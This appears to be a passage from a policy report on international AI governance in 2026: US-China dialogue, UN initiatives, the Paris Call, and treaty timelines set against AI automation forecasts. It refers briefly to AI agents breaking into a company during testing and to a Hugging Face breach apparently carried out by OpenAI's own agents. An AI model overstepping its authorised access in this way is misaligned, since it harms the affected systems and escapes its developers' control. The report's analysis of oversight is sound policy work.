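If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company during a test, a quick call through the channel could stop the Chinese government from treating it as an attack by the United States. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI took more than a week to connect its own agents with the breach at Hugging Face, so a government might have nothing to report until it was too late. The analysts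 quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough in the summit, but thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Their public positions were far apart. In Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warns that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi calls for the technology to remain under human control. Xi sounds closer to supporting a global authority, but a government behind in a race has an obvious interest in asking the country ahead to be careful. Xi has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

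The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new agreement would work. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. The agreement also doesn't cover the commercial and research systems that developers are most likely to lose control of.

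### Efforts by everyone else

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it, but neither body can impose rules on states. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the next chance to review them, and perhaps give them more power, is in 2027 or 2028. Members can propose resolutions before then, but General Assembly resolutions on such matters are only recommendations.

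AI dominated the opening week of the UN General Assembly in September. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, recounts the events. On Monday the scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On Wednesday Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for model testing. So the heads of two leading American AI companies were asking for more international governance than their president would accept.

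The 22 countries want binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation. Singapore joined their call, and its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on September 26 that governments should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps an institution to set technical standards. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment and a way to intervene when systems misbehave.

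A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions, but leaves the hard obligations for later. This makes it easier to sign, but the delay can be long. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions came into force in 2005. They moved faster on ozone, adopting a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol two years later.

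On November 9, governments and companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration that President Macron had organised. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including Britain, France, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

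Developers who signed it commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use, which covers the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began. But the commitment applies only to operations "within their control". Mistral, one of the signatories, publishes the weights of many of its models and cannot shut down copies that other people run. The developers also promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate", which lets them decide when it is appropriate.

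Two weeks later Guterres, whose term runs until the end of the year, spoke at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. He asked that within a year governments develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, describes international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for breakthroughs.

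| Initiative | Who has joined | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both governments | Political agreement to communicate, with no limits on AI |
| Shenzhen understandings on guardrails and military AI | Both presidents | Statements of intent |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all UN members | Advice and discussion |
| Declaration led by Finland and Norway | 22 countries at its adoption | None, though it calls for binding oversight |
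| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies on the Dutch list | None |
| UN framework convention | Nobody, since it is only an idea | Would bind countries that ratified it |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody yet | Depends on what governments write |

No binding international rule limits how capable an AI system may be, or requires anyone to show that people can control it before a developer trains or uses it. The EU's AI Act does bind companies that sell models in Europe, and American export controls bind anyone who wants American chips. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the countries that ratify it, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security.

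### Treaties and the developers' timetable

IFP reports that leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, one to two years from now. The companies have commercial reasons to sound confident, and METR's simple forecast is slower, with more than 99% of research tasks automated by 2032. Even on that timeline, a treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would come too late.

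The table applies the pace of earlier agreements to talks that begin in January 2027.

| Agreement | From formal start to entry into force | An AI treaty at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 1961 to March 1970 | 2035 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | July 1969 to March 1975 | 2032 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | November 1969 to October 1972 | Late 2029 |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 to January 1989 | Early 2029 |
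| New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | May 2009 to February 2011 | Autumn 2028 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | July to October 1963 | Spring 2027 |

The faster agreements had advantages that an AI treaty lacks. New START replaced an earlier treaty, so negotiators already had definitions and inspection methods to adapt. The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed years of failed talks on banning all nuclear tests. The two sides succeeded in 1963 largely by leaving out underground tests, because they could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. They continued testing underground for decades, and their arsenals kept growing.

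An AI agreement could cover only the largest data centres at first. This would be quick to negotiate and fairly easy to check, but it would leave out the small sites and copied models that make violations hard to detect.

### Whether political will can change quickly

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow development but did not ask for an immediate halt. According to IFP, the letter rests on three claims: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

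IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but considers the other two claims harder to measure. It notes that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and proposes a conditional version in which governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were too dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would have reason to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or useful applications of existing models.

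A rule that applies only once AI companies reach a set threshold suits two governments that disagree about the danger, because a sceptical government gives up nothing unless the threshold is reached. But companies may not notice when they have reached it, as METR thought might have happened at Anthropic.

Amodei supports slowing down but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Calling it undesirable is a judgement about benefits and authoritarian states, while calling it infeasible is a political prediction, and the people who make that prediction can influence whether it comes true. If every company and government treats a halt as impossible, nobody prepares for one, and it becomes harder to carry out. But Balakrishnan, who has no AI company to protect, also thinks it is too late for a halt. Huang and Zuckerberg want to continue at full speed, so the industry would not be united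 even behind a slowdown.

People who expect political will to change fast reply that governments would negotiate an AI deal in a crisis, not like an ordinary treaty. In October 1962, after President Kennedy learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and a small group of advisers reached a settlement with the Soviet Union in thirteen days. In an AI crisis, two rival governments might spend a few weeks negotiating an interim deal to freeze the largest training runs for about three months. They would verify the freeze with the spies, satellites and inspectors they already have, and use the time to design a more durable agreement.

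There is a serious possibility that rival states will agree in time, because an executive agreement between two leaders avoids ratification, which can take years. Opinion has already moved a long way, and by September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for slower development. Governments can also spend enormous amounts once they are frightened, as they did during the Covid pandemic.

The Hugging Face attack alarmed the industry, the scientific panel and dozens of governments, but more than four months later there is no international limit on AI. The results so far include a voluntary accord between American companies, a communication channel with China and several declarations. This suggests that rival states would need a bigger fright before they agreed to a limit. A worse incident might produce a stronger response, but it might also make rival governments suspect each other of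 an attack, or cause irreversible damage before anyone could negotiate.

The Cuban missile crisis also ended partly because Kennedy had photographs of the missiles and both leaders understood what a nuclear war would mean. Two presidents arguing about an AI system might have no comparable evidence, and their advisers might disagree about whether it was dangerous. IFP wants the United States to prepare by building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify and using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines. If a crisis came before that work was finished, the interim deal would have to rely on methods that can find very large data centres but would miss many smaller ones.
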